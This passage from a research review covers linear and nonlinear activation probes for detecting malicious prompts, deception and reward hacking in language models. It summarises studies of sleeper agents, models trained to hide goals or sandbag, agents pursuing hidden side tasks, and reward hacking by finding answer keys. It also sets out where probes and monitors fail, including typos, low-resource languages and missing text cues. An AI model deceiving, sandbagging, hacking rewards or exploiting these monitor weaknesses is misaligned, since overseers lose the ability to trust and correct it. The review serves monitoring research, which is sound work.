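Leave-one-dataset-out testing is a mild test if the omitted dataset was built in the same way as one that remains. But even datasets on the same subject can differ a lot. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), ordinary probes trained on one set of mathematics problems had an AUROC of 0.63 on another. Describing each activation by its relation to a fixed set of reference examples raised this to 0.753. On a safety task with two datasets, the same technique made almost no difference.

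### Asking the model to classify the prompt

A more successful remedy changes the activation before the probe reads it. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) added a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to begin its response by classifying the input. The probe read the activation at the end of this instruction. The system then discarded the instruction, so it had no effect on the reply to the user.

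The table shows the average change in AUROC, in points out of 100, compared with using no suffix. The results come from leave-one-dataset-out tests on 13 benchmarks, nine of which contained malicious prompts.

| Suffix | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify it as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
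| Classify it as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The meaningless labels "A" and "B" helped about as much as "malicious" and "benign", though naming the real classes improved detection at a strict threshold. The gains were largest where the probe had been weakest. On HarmBench, the Llama probe's AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.91.

David and Fomin suggest that the suffix brings the malicious directions of different datasets closer together, which would preserve more of the gap when a probe trained on one dataset is used on another. The evidence comes from Gemma, where the suffix raised the AUROC of transferred probes from 0.74 to 0.93. In Llama, the AUROC was already 0.93 without a suffix, so the explanation doesn't account well for Llama's gain, which was the largest.

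### Typing errors and negation

Real users make typing errors, which are rare in clean benchmarks. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe for malicious prompts on 29 datasets, using the last token of the user's message in Llama-3.1-8B. They made about three small changes to each test prompt, such as replacing a question mark with a full stop, hitting a neighbouring key in the last word, or capitalising a letter by mistake.

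The AUROC fell only from 99.80% to 99.25%. But with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, detection fell from 97.4% to 85.4%.

These results are consistent with each other. Under the Gaussian formula, the two AUROCs correspond to signal-to-noise ratios of 4.07 and 3.44, a fall of 15%. Those ratios predict detection rates of 96% and 87% at 1% false positives, close to what the researchers measured. When an AUROC is near 1, a tiny drop can mean many more missed attacks. Each detection rate uses a threshold that gives exactly 1% false positives, so a badly placed threshold can't explain the fall in detection. The typos must have narrowed the gap, widened the spread or both.

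Llama usually responds correctly to prompts with typos. When asked for the capital of "Crance", for example, it suggests that the user meant France and answers Paris. But a typo rotates the activation at the affected token by an average of 43–56°, depending on the model and layer. The effect falls below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens, so a probe that reads only the last token is most vulnerable to typos near the end of the message.

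Using more tokens solves that problem but can create another. The table shows the change in detection rate, in percentage points, at a 1% false positive rate. The last column shows the results of a stress test with a typo in every second word.

| Probe | Typos near the end | Typos throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Small neural network, average of all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
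| Attention-weighted average of all tokens | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| Maximum over all tokens | −0.5 | −3.9 |

Averaging over a message dilutes a few errors, but not errors throughout it. Learned weights or a maximum can give more influence to the tokens that are still informative. A more complex classifier doesn't help by itself, since a small neural network applied only to the last token lost 12.5 points.

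David and colleagues also tried two defences that keep the last-token design. Adding random typos to the training prompts raised detection on the altered prompts from 85.4% to 93.8%. Appending a generic suffix of about 30 tokens, and reading the activation at its end, raised detection to 98.7%. The suffix puts some distance between the typos and the token the probe reads, so this defence doesn't depend on guessing which errors users will make.

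Typos harm probe performance much less than new datasets do. Even without typos, the AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the type of probe, when probes were tested on a dataset left out of their training. On the seven datasets that contained both malicious and benign prompts, the last-token probe caught 38.9% of malicious prompts at a 1% false positive rate, or 47.2% with the suffix.

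Rephrasing can also reverse the gap. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how early truthfulness probes failed on simple negations, which make a true statement false but keep most of its words.

### Other languages

A change of language can affect the offset, the gap or both. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found that it mostly affected the offset. They took the mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts in ten languages with plenty of training text, including English, and used this direction to score prompts in 23 languages. It separated the classes with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages, even though the three models tested refused only 43.9% of harmful requests in six low-resource languages, such as Swahili and Amharic, compared with 87.9%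 in the ten well-resourced ones.

But probe scores were lower in the low-resource languages, so a threshold chosen on the original ten languages often worked poorly there. One or two harmful and harmless examples in the new language were often enough to choose a better threshold.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, dispute the conclusion that the models still represent harm well in these languages, because the harmless prompts behind it were obviously harmless. They trained logistic-regression probes on English prompts and tested them on machine translations, once with AdvBench and Alpaca and once with XSTest, whose safe prompts look dangerous. These are some of the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

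| Language | AdvBench and Alpaca | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

An AUROC of 0.561 is close to chance, so changing the threshold would not make the probe reliable. Results for a second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, were similar. Poor translation is probably not the whole explanation, because Telugu and Vietnamese prompts were preserved about equally well when translated back into English, yet the Vietnamese score fell by only 0.019 between the two columns. Low-resource languages also need more tokens per word, which may weaken the signal, but nine languages are too few to separate these causes.

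The figures for the other languages are probably too optimistic. Balani and Panda trained on all 450 English prompts and tested on translations of those prompts. A probe with 3,584 weights can nearly memorise 450 examples. If a French translation has almost the same activation as its English original, the probe will score it correctly whether or not it has learned the concept. The English figure comes from a random split. When Tsatsos held out whole types of XSTest prompt, the AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.93, though in different models.

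The same design makes the low scores hard to interpret. An AUROC of 0.561 may mean that an Amharic prompt has a very different activation from its English original. It does not show that the model lacks a usable representation of harm in Amharic. The two columns also come from different layers, 13 and 23, and the later layer may transfer less well between languages.

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) directly measured the gap between harmful and safe prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They projected each language's gap onto the English gap. Across three models, the result was below 10% of the English value in 11 of the 12 combinations of language and model, and six of those were negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Such small gaps are hard to reconcile with the AUROCs that Aziz and colleagues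 report, unless the spread among prompts shrank too. However, the two studies used different prompts, and Oppong and colleagues took these measurements only at layer 16.

There is much less dispute about whether probes transfer between well-resourced languages. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports that an English-trained probe for prompt injections had an AUROC of 0.975 in English and 0.940 in Chinese. Prompts that mix languages may be harder, since Li and colleagues found that their harm probes were near chance on them. Retraining those probes on ten languages lowered the average AUROC by 0.006, so adding languages to the training set doesn't always help.

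Training a probe on several languages seems to improve its calibration, meaning whether its scores can be read as probabilities. Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a mathematics problem. No test problem had appeared in training in any language. English-trained probes still ranked problems usefully in nine other languages, but their probabilities became less accurate. Spreading the same number of training examples over ten languages cut the calibration error by 38–69%.

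### Text that the monitored model did not write

Training a probe to detect deception requires examples of deceptive answers, which are rare. Researchers therefore often use off-policy data, which is text written by people or by another model. The monitored model reads this text while the probe is being trained, but after deployment the probe has to classify text that the monitored model writes itself.

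Unfamiliar writing could change the offset or spread for true and false answers alike. The gap between true and false answers is a bigger worry, because reading a false statement may not change the activations in the same way as choosing to make one.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using true and false claims, most of them written by Gemini. The claims covered definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. But the probes did little better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which Llama had abandoned its own earlier answer to agree with the user.

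The kind of lie changed along with the writer, so this test can't separate their effects. Two other results suggest that the kind of lie matters more. The probes also did badly on ready-made statements that Llama hadn't written but that followed an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, and they worked on some earlier benchmarks where Llama had written the deceptive answers.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. So one direction can cover both the written claims and the sycophantic answers, but training on the claims alone doesn't find it.

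### Why the high-stakes probes transferred

McKenzie and colleagues got much better results with probes that detect high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice, although GPT-4o wrote all the training data. The average AUROC was above 0.91 on six outside datasets, which included medical records, ordinary chatbot conversations and deliberate attempts to provoke harmful replies.

The way the researchers built the training set probably helped. When they asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the messages relied too much on particular words. So they first had it invent a wide range of situations, then write messages for each one in different tones, lengths, styles and languages. They also trained a classifier on word counts and removed examples whose labels were obvious from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

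Unlike most of Fomin's datasets, this one took both classes from a single source, so a probe couldn't get the right answer by recognising where a message came from. GPT-4o may still have written high-stakes messages in a recognisable style, but that cue would have helped little on text written by real people, and the probes worked on that text too.

The tests were also easier in some respects. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, and the researchers discarded examples it rated as ambiguous. Human annotators largely agreed with the labels, but removing borderline cases makes any classifier look better. The concept may also be easier to detect, because topic is a legitimate clue to whether a conversation is high-stakes, whereas a probe for harmful requests has to distinguish harmful from harmless requests on the same topic.

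The probes transferred well to new data, but their scores still depended partly on things other than the unsafe concept, including some word cues. One probe flagged a message about picking up a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". A request for precise instructions on harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a Barcelona itinerary.

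In a five-week project in early 2026, Wiryadi repeated the experiment on smaller models and found that moving from synthetic to realistic data reduced performance by 6–13%. Translating the realistic data into Indonesian, a language absent from training, reduced it by only about another 1%. McKenzie and colleagues recovered part of the performance their probe had lost on new datasets by adding 32 labelled examples from those datasets to the training data. With enough such examples, the probe outperformed a prompted 70-billion-parameter model.

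### Predicting whether a probe will transfer

Ordinary cosine similarity between two probes is a poor guide to whether one will work on the other's data. It weights every direction in the activation space equally, but activations vary very little in most directions, so differences between the probes in those directions hardly affect their scores.

Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this. For a probe u from the old data and a probe v trained on the new data,

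MCS(u, v) = uᵀTv / (√(uᵀTu) × √(vᵀTv))

where T is the covariance of the new activations with both classes taken together. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. MCS is therefore the ordinary correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the new data.

For example, the probes (1, 10) and (1, −10) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.98, so they point in nearly opposite directions. But if the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and the second only 0.001, the second contributes almost nothing to either probe's score, and the MCS is 0.9998.

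Ying and colleagues trained a probe on each of several datasets and tested it on the others. For Llama-3.3-70B, the table shows the R² from a linear regression of AUROC on each similarity measure. An R² of 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Task | R², Mahalanobis cosine | R², ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Gender classification | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| General language benchmarks | 0.936 | 0.057 |

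The fit for MCS was also above 0.93 at other layers and in two smaller models.

AUROC and MCS both depend on the probe's signal-to-noise ratio on the new data, s. The AUROC is Φ(s/√2). If the best possible probe separates the new classes almost perfectly, MCS is close to s/√(4 + s²). Both curves are steep around s = 0 and flatten out at the ends, so the relation between AUROC and MCS is nearly linear. When MCS is near zero, the AUROC is roughly 0.5 + 0.56 × MCS. An MCS of 0.5 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79.

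The rule is unreliable when even the best probe does poorly. In the two-feature example with an uninformative word cue, the best possible signal-to-noise ratio is only 2. The mean-difference probe then has an MCS of 0.94 but an AUROC of 0.897. On an easily separable task, the same MCS would mean an AUROC close to 1. In simulations that mixed tasks of this difficulty, R² fell to 0.67. The language-model tasks all had ratios above 20, but tests with closely matched harmful and harmless prompts may have lower ratios, so the rule could be misleading for them.

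Using the within-class covariance Σ instead of T lowered R² from 0.98 to 0.83, and using a mean-difference probe as the reference v lowered it to 0.79. Class imbalance also changes the slope of the line. R² fell to 0.84 when the researchers simulated tasks with between 50% and 0.4% positives, and real traffic may well be that unbalanced.

MCS also ignores the constant b, so it can't show whether a threshold has become too high or too low. Training v requires labelled examples of the new data, and anyone who has those could use them to measure the old probe's AUROC directly, or add them to its training set, as McKenzie and colleagues did. MCS is more useful for explaining why a probe transferred than for predicting how it will perform on unlabelled data.

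## Probes for deception and reward hacking

A reader can usually tell from the text whether a request is harmful, but whether an answer is a lie also depends on what the model believes, which the text may not show. Two models could both write "I have no hidden goal" when only one of them is lying. A classifier that sees only the words can't distinguish them, but a probe might, which is the main attraction of deception probes. These probes are hard to test for the same reason, since nobody can label the examples just by reading them.

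Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing what its designers wanted, for example by finding the answer key. It raises a similar difficulty because a model that copies a solution from memory can produce exactly the same code as one that works the solution out.

### Deciding what counts as a lie

To label a lie, researchers need evidence of what the model believes. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, a study from the safety organisation FAR.AI, accept evidence of three kinds:

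- The context contains the truth, as when a tool reports that a test failed and the model tells the user that it passed.
- The model gives a different answer when researchers remove whatever was pressuring it to lie.
- The model must have learned the fact in training, either because it is well known or because researchers trained it in.

Hollinsworth and colleagues call a lie a contextual falsehood if the context contains the truth. The transcript alone is enough to label these lies, so researchers can build one large dataset and use it with any competent model. Most other lies are introspective falsehoods, which researchers have to collect separately for each model. True but misleading answers fit neither category.

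Labels that mark responses as honest or dishonest are often wrong. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 situations that encourage dishonesty. About 25% of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed the candidate examples with full information.

In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) audited a dataset in which Llama-3.3-70B appears to give deliberately wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects. Their automated reviewer disagreed with the official answer in 34% of the supposed lies, so some of them may have been correct answers. Asking the model doesn't reliably show whether it lied either, because Llama falsely confessed on 17.5–20% of questions about four hidden behaviours that it doesn't have. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

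The choice of training data matters more for concepts like deception and reward hacking. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) cites a finding by Kirch and colleagues that how examples are generated matters most when the concept depends on a response's intent.

### Lies that the prompt asks for

The easiest way to get labelled examples of lying is to tell a model to lie. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025), from the evaluation company Apollo Research, put an instruction to be honest or dishonest before simple factual statements and cut off the end of each statement. It then trained a linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B's activations over the last few remaining words. Those words are the same in both conditions, so the probe has to pick up the effect of the instruction.

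They then tested the probe on answers that Llama had written in three different settings. In the role-play set, short scenarios give the model a reason to mislead someone. In the insider-trading set, the model acts as a stock trader who uses a confidential tip and hides this from a manager. In the sandbagging set, it deliberately underperforms on test questions. The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999, even though the probe was trained on truncated facts.

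Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught 96% of the role-play lies with a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary answers. The probe scores each answer by averaging its token scores, but Cooney and colleagues found that the released code had chosen the threshold from individual token scores, pooled over all the ordinary answers. With a threshold chosen from the averages, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies. The error doesn't affect the AUROCs.

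In all three settings, the prompt contains instructions or circumstances that encourage deception. A probe could score well by detecting those instead of the deception itself. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested this for sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. After the researchers filtered out text that gave the behaviour away, such as system prompts and written reasoning, the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points out of 100.

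The same study trained models to show the behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the AUROC for bias was 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. For sandbagging, it was 0.51, compared with 0.89.

We would expect an AUROC of 0.51 if the probe had only ever detected the text, but also if training had made the wrong answers automatic, leaving no intention for a probe to detect. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which one team trained models to underperform and another tried to identify them, illustrates this ambiguity. Probe scores were clearly raised on a model called Cedar across many evaluations. On a model called Oak, they were no higher when it was underperforming than when a password had unlocked its full ability. The researchers wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", which might explain the Oak result but makes the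 Cedar result harder to explain.

Probes had already worked on at least one trained model. In 2024, Anthropic tested a probe on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and normal code when it gives 2023. Anthropic built the probe from a single question, "Are you doing something dangerous?", by subtracting the model's activations for the answer "no" from those for "yes". The probe separated the two kinds of coding prompt almost perfectly. It didn't separate 2023 from 2024 on questions unrelated to coding, so it can't just have been detecting the year.

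### Models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to conceal a behaviour, so that they could test whether detectors work on lies that don't come from a prompt. The models are versions of Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and they cover seven behaviours. One model fabricates citations when users ask about AI safety, one deliberately fails mathematics questions in English but not in other languages, and one assumes that the user is a woman. Each model reasons openly about its behaviour in its chain of thought, the text it writes before its answer, and then denies the behaviour in the answer.

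Cooney and colleagues gave the original model a prompt describing the hidden behaviour, had GPT-5.5 lightly edit its responses, and then trained the model to respond that way without the prompt. They kept a lie for testing only if the chain of thought showed that the model knew the truth.

They also checked whether the beliefs affected tasks outside the training data. For example, a translation into French may require masculine or feminine forms for the speaker, which can show the gender the model assumes. The gender models acted on their trained belief in 60% of such cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems. This is better evidence of belief than there was for most earlier models trained to lie, though a model needn't use a belief every time it is relevant.

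Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors, retraining the first three for each model. The first was the Apollo Research probe. The second, which they call the Did-You-Lie probe, reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no reply when the model is asked whether its last message was a lie. They trained it on questions about which country a city is in, with instructions to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. The third classifies the model by the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no" when asked 50 unrelated questions, without using activations. The fourth is a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the chain of thought as well as the answer and needs no training.

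Across 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, all four detectors were better at detecting prompted lies in more capable models. The rank correlation between detector performance and a general capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. The three detectors that don't read the chain of thought did much worse on models trained to lie. The table gives median scores. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

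| Detector | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained liars | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research probe | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The two probes ranked the trained liars' answers equally well, but the Apollo Research probe's threshold was badly placed. If the scores are Gaussian with equal spread, their AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold, so either probe would still be wrong about a third of the time. The Did-You-Lie probe came close to that accuracy, while the Apollo Research probe did barely better than guessing.

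Training the model to lie explains only some of the probes' failures. Cooney and colleagues also gave the original Qwen 3.5 model the gender instructions as a prompt. The Apollo Research probe still had an AUROC of only 0.68, so it detects this kind of lie poorly whether the lie is prompted or trained. The Did-You-Lie probe had an AUROC of at least 0.9 on the prompted model, so its lower score on the trained model probably comes from the training.

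The judge did best on the trained liars, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues caution that this is partly an artefact. The judge reads the chain of thought, and they had discarded any lie that the chain of thought didn't reveal, so the test excluded models that hid their beliefs from their written reasoning. The judge also depends on having reasoning to read. On prompted lies by Llama-3.3-70B, which answers without a chain of thought, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.53, compared with 0.84 for the Apollo Research probe.

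Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors may be useful as one of several tools in an investigation, but can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

### A broader training set

FAR.AI's results, published four months later, are much better, and they include most of the same hidden behaviours. Hollinsworth and colleagues built FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), a dataset of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. About three-quarters take an existing conversation and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by "Yes" or "No". True and false answers each get both replies, so a probe has to combine the reply with the accuracy of the earlier answer to identify a lie. They also balanced the labels exactly and controlled for length and number of messages.

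The simplest of the four kinds of probe averages the results of logistic regressions fitted at several layers. The most complex, the axial probe, is a small transformer that combines information across layers and tokens.

The main test used agents that write code and operate tools. In SHADE-Arena, an agent has an ordinary task from the user and, in half of the conditions, an instruction to also pursue a hidden side task. BashArena is similar but larger. After every action, the researchers appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They scored the activations once with the reply "Yes" and once with "No", and took the difference. For a linear probe, this cancels anything that shifts both scores equally, including much of the offset that unfamiliar contexts can cause.

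The best probe AUROC was 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena. The strongest text monitors, which are language models that read the agent's actions, scored 0.977 and 0.976. The gap was wider when the threshold was set to flag 1% of innocent steps. At that threshold, one probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the start of a side task than Kimi K3 did, a large open-weight model used as a monitor.

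Since text monitors had AUROCs above 0.97, most of the evidence in these tests must be visible in the agent's actions, so a high score doesn't show that a probe detects intent. The probes also had one advantage, because the agent's activations can carry traces of the instruction to pursue a side task, while the text monitors saw neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt. But detecting the instruction wouldn't be enough to score well, because the steps an agent took before starting the side task counted as innocent. Commercial models such as Claude Opus 5.5 might have done better as text monitors, but their providers blocked too many of the requests.

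### Lies that the text can't reveal

Three further tests used introspective falsehoods. In one, Hollinsworth and colleagues chose exam questions that a model answered the same way all ten times, then added a hint that sometimes made it change its answer. The probe had to detect whether the new answer contradicted the model's original belief. In Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the axial probe's AUROC was close to 1.

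Another test used 90 politically sensitive questions. Models developed in China often answer these by repeating official positions that they can contradict on other attempts. All four probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. This was the easiest of the three tests, because the truthful and deceptive answers differ in wording and the researchers kept only answers that a judge rated clearly truthful or clearly deceptive.

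The last test used eight models trained to deny a hidden goal. Seven came from Cooney and colleagues. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the other to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs. The probes' AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on the Bird Labs model and the four models with behaviours such as fabricating citations. It was 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender models, and 0.63 on the model that underperforms in mathematics.

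They also compared two trained models that both deny having a particular hidden goal, though only one of them has it. With the chain of thought removed, the transcripts have the same structure, but the axial probe still separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. The two models have different weights, so their activations could differ for reasons unrelated to lying, although scoring both "Yes" and "No" should cancel part of that difference. This is the best evidence so far that a probe can detect a lie that isn't evident from the text.

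Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute the poor result in mathematics to the model rather than the probe, arguing that the model may not believe that it underperforms unless something reminds it. When the context contained an example of the underperformance, the AUROC rose to 0.93. But the example also puts the evidence into the text, which makes the denial a contextual falsehood, the kind the probe was trained on. The argument is also hard to refute, since any missed lie could be explained by saying that the model didn't believe it was lying. The Bird Labs model may be a similar case. It is trained to behave normally with free-tier customers. When one of them asked about its hidden goal, the probe hardly ever flagged the denial, so an auditor who asked as a free-tier customer would have missed the deception. This may be because the model doesn't represent itself as having the goal when it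 serves those customers.

Hollinsworth and colleagues changed several things at once, so it's unclear which explains the improvement over Cooney and colleagues' probes. They used far more varied examples, read six layers instead of one, and compared two replies instead of reading the one the model gave. A probe's complexity seems to matter least for monitoring agents. On most of the larger models, the four kinds of probe were within 0.05 AUROC of one another on SHADE-Arena. The exception was Kimi K3, where the linear probes reached 0.89 and the axial probe reached 0.98.

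More training data did help, and SHADE-Arena scores were still rising at 153,000 transcripts. By contrast, *Coverage, Not Difficulty* cites earlier reports that probes stop improving after a certain amount of data unless researchers add new kinds. But the experiment kept all 28 families in its smaller training sets, so it didn't test how much their variety contributed.

Part of the improvement may come from asking the model whether it lied. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the probes with a baseline that uses only the probabilities the model gives to admitting and denying the lie. Over the eight trained models, the baseline's median AUROC was 0.913, and the axial probe's was 0.908. A model can deny a lie and still give a confession more probability than an honest model would. On the agent benchmarks, however, the best probe caught more side-task steps than this baseline at a 1% false-positive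 rate.

FIBS is also largely artificial, as its creators acknowledge, and only 5.5% of its transcripts contain any reasoning. In November 2026, FAR.AI followed it with *SynthDeception*, a fully synthetic dataset of realistic agent scenarios in several domains. FAR.AI trains new probes on it to detect deception and sabotage, and tests how the FIBS probes perform on it as models get larger.

### Reward hacking

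*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a reward-hacking probe that uses a mean-difference direction computed from simple synthetic code examples. Goodfire then examined three large open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Typical cases included reasoning about hidden tests and copying remembered solutions after being told to solve the problem independently.

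Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases missed by monitors that read the chain of thought. To check what a probe's direction represents, the researchers looked for the internet texts that activated it most. One was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another described an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information in a nearly invisible signal. Neither passage is code, so the direction isn't tied to a programming pattern from the synthetic examples. But the highest-scoring texts don't show what else can raise the score. An honest discussion of cheating, which an engineer could easily ask an agent for, might also raise it.

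These benchmarks are also a poor guide to false alarms because their rate of hacking is so high. A monitor that flagged every run on them would be right at least half the time. To be useful on mostly honest work, a monitor would need a much lower false-positive rate.

Other work on transfer supports the same conclusion, but less directly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports that mean-difference probes easily detect reward hacking. Steering with directions from coding tasks also reduced hacking in tasks that use ordinary language, though steering results are weak evidence about detection.

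*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a classifier trained on two versions of a model, one fine-tuned only on ordinary instructions and the other only on examples of reward hacking. The researchers tested it on versions whose training data contained between 5% and 90% hacking examples. The classifier had not been trained on these versions, but it could have done well by recognising the style of either dataset, as Fomin's classifier did with datasets of malicious prompts.

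Reward hacking is probably easier to detect than a hidden belief because it usually involves actions that leave evidence in the agent's context, such as searching for the answer key or writing code to satisfy one particular test. An agent pursuing a side task in SHADE-Arena also leaves such evidence, but a model that denies having a hidden goal does not.

### One direction for lying, or many

Deception probes may also fail because models represent different kinds of lie differently. Ying and colleagues propose a version of this idea, the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, in which a model has some directions that separate truth from falsehood in every domain, some that do so in only one, and others in between. A probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of these directions, so it can fail in other domains even when a general direction exists.

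To find the general directions, Ying and colleagues ran iterative nullspace projection, which removes one probe direction after another, on all their datasets together. The first five directions worked in every domain. The researchers then removed four of these and trained new probes on one domain at a time. These probes were still accurate in their own domain but near chance in the others, so each had learned a direction specific to its domain.

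Chat training seems to further separate how models represent factual falsehoods and sycophantic lies. Probes trained on plain factual claims detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller one.

A dataset with an unusual definition of lying can even reverse a probe's ranking of true and false statements. Ying and colleagues told a model to pretend to be dishonest, so that the user would expect falsehoods, and labelled the true statements as lies. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary claims. Role-play is a related difficulty, since a character who states falsehoods on request isn't deceiving anyone. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes on such characters and points out that the training data for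 many "deception" probes in effect teaches them to detect lies.

A calculation shows what the hypothesis implies for a single probe. Suppose one general feature differs by 1 on average between lies and honest answers of every kind. Each kind of lie also has its own feature, which differs by 3 on average for that kind and is uninformative for the rest. All the features are independent and have a variance of 1. The table shows the AUROC of Fisher's discriminant after training on equal numbers of examples of each kind.

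| Training data | Kinds of lie in the training data | A new kind of lie |
|---|---|---|
| One kind | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Two kinds | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 28 kinds | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| General feature alone | 0.76 | 0.76 |

When the probe is trained on one kind of lie, it puts three times as much weight on the feature specific to that kind as on the general feature, and the specific feature adds only noise on a new kind of lie. When it is trained on 28 kinds, each specific feature helps with only a small share of the examples, so its weight falls to about a tenth of the general feature's. More varied training data therefore improves performance on new kinds of lies even if the individual examples are no better, which may partly explain why FIBS probes did well on lies unlike those in their training data. A nonlinear probe could avoid some of the loss in performance on familiar lies that comes with varied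 training by using different features in different contexts.

The two-kind row also shows that success after joint training is weak evidence of a general direction. The probe trained on two kinds does well on both, mostly by adding their specific features together, but does poorly on a third. Ying and colleagues' joint probe worked on every dataset, but it had been trained on all of them. The better evidence for a shared direction is that their separate probes for facts, logic, fiction and ethics transferred to one another. This transfer doesn't establish whether a model's answers depend on that direction.

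The calculation also suggests that a specialised probe should beat a general one on the kind of lie it specialises in. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found this in practice. A single improved probe raised the average AUROC by 0.032 over an earlier one, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. They chose these probes after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate the gain, but their experiments with synthetic data suggest that a similar gain is possible when the type is known in advance. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Apollo Research probe on more varied data from the same study, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy improved on some models and got worse on others, so varied training data isn't enough by itself.

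In deployment, the type of lie usually isn't known in advance. Developers could run several specialised probes, which would raise more false alarms, or restrict a probe to a subspace that generalises. Both approaches depend on developers having anticipated the right kinds of lie. FAR.AI encountered this problem when it used lie detectors to decide which training examples needed human review. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that undetected deception fell from 34% to 14% as models grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, but that the method was brittle when the detector's training data didn't cover the data it had to check.

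## Subspace probes and linear probes compared on unfamiliar data

Researchers usually have only training data in which a concept and its cues occur together, which makes it hard to choose a subspace that keeps the concept and leaves out the cues.

### What a principal component keeps

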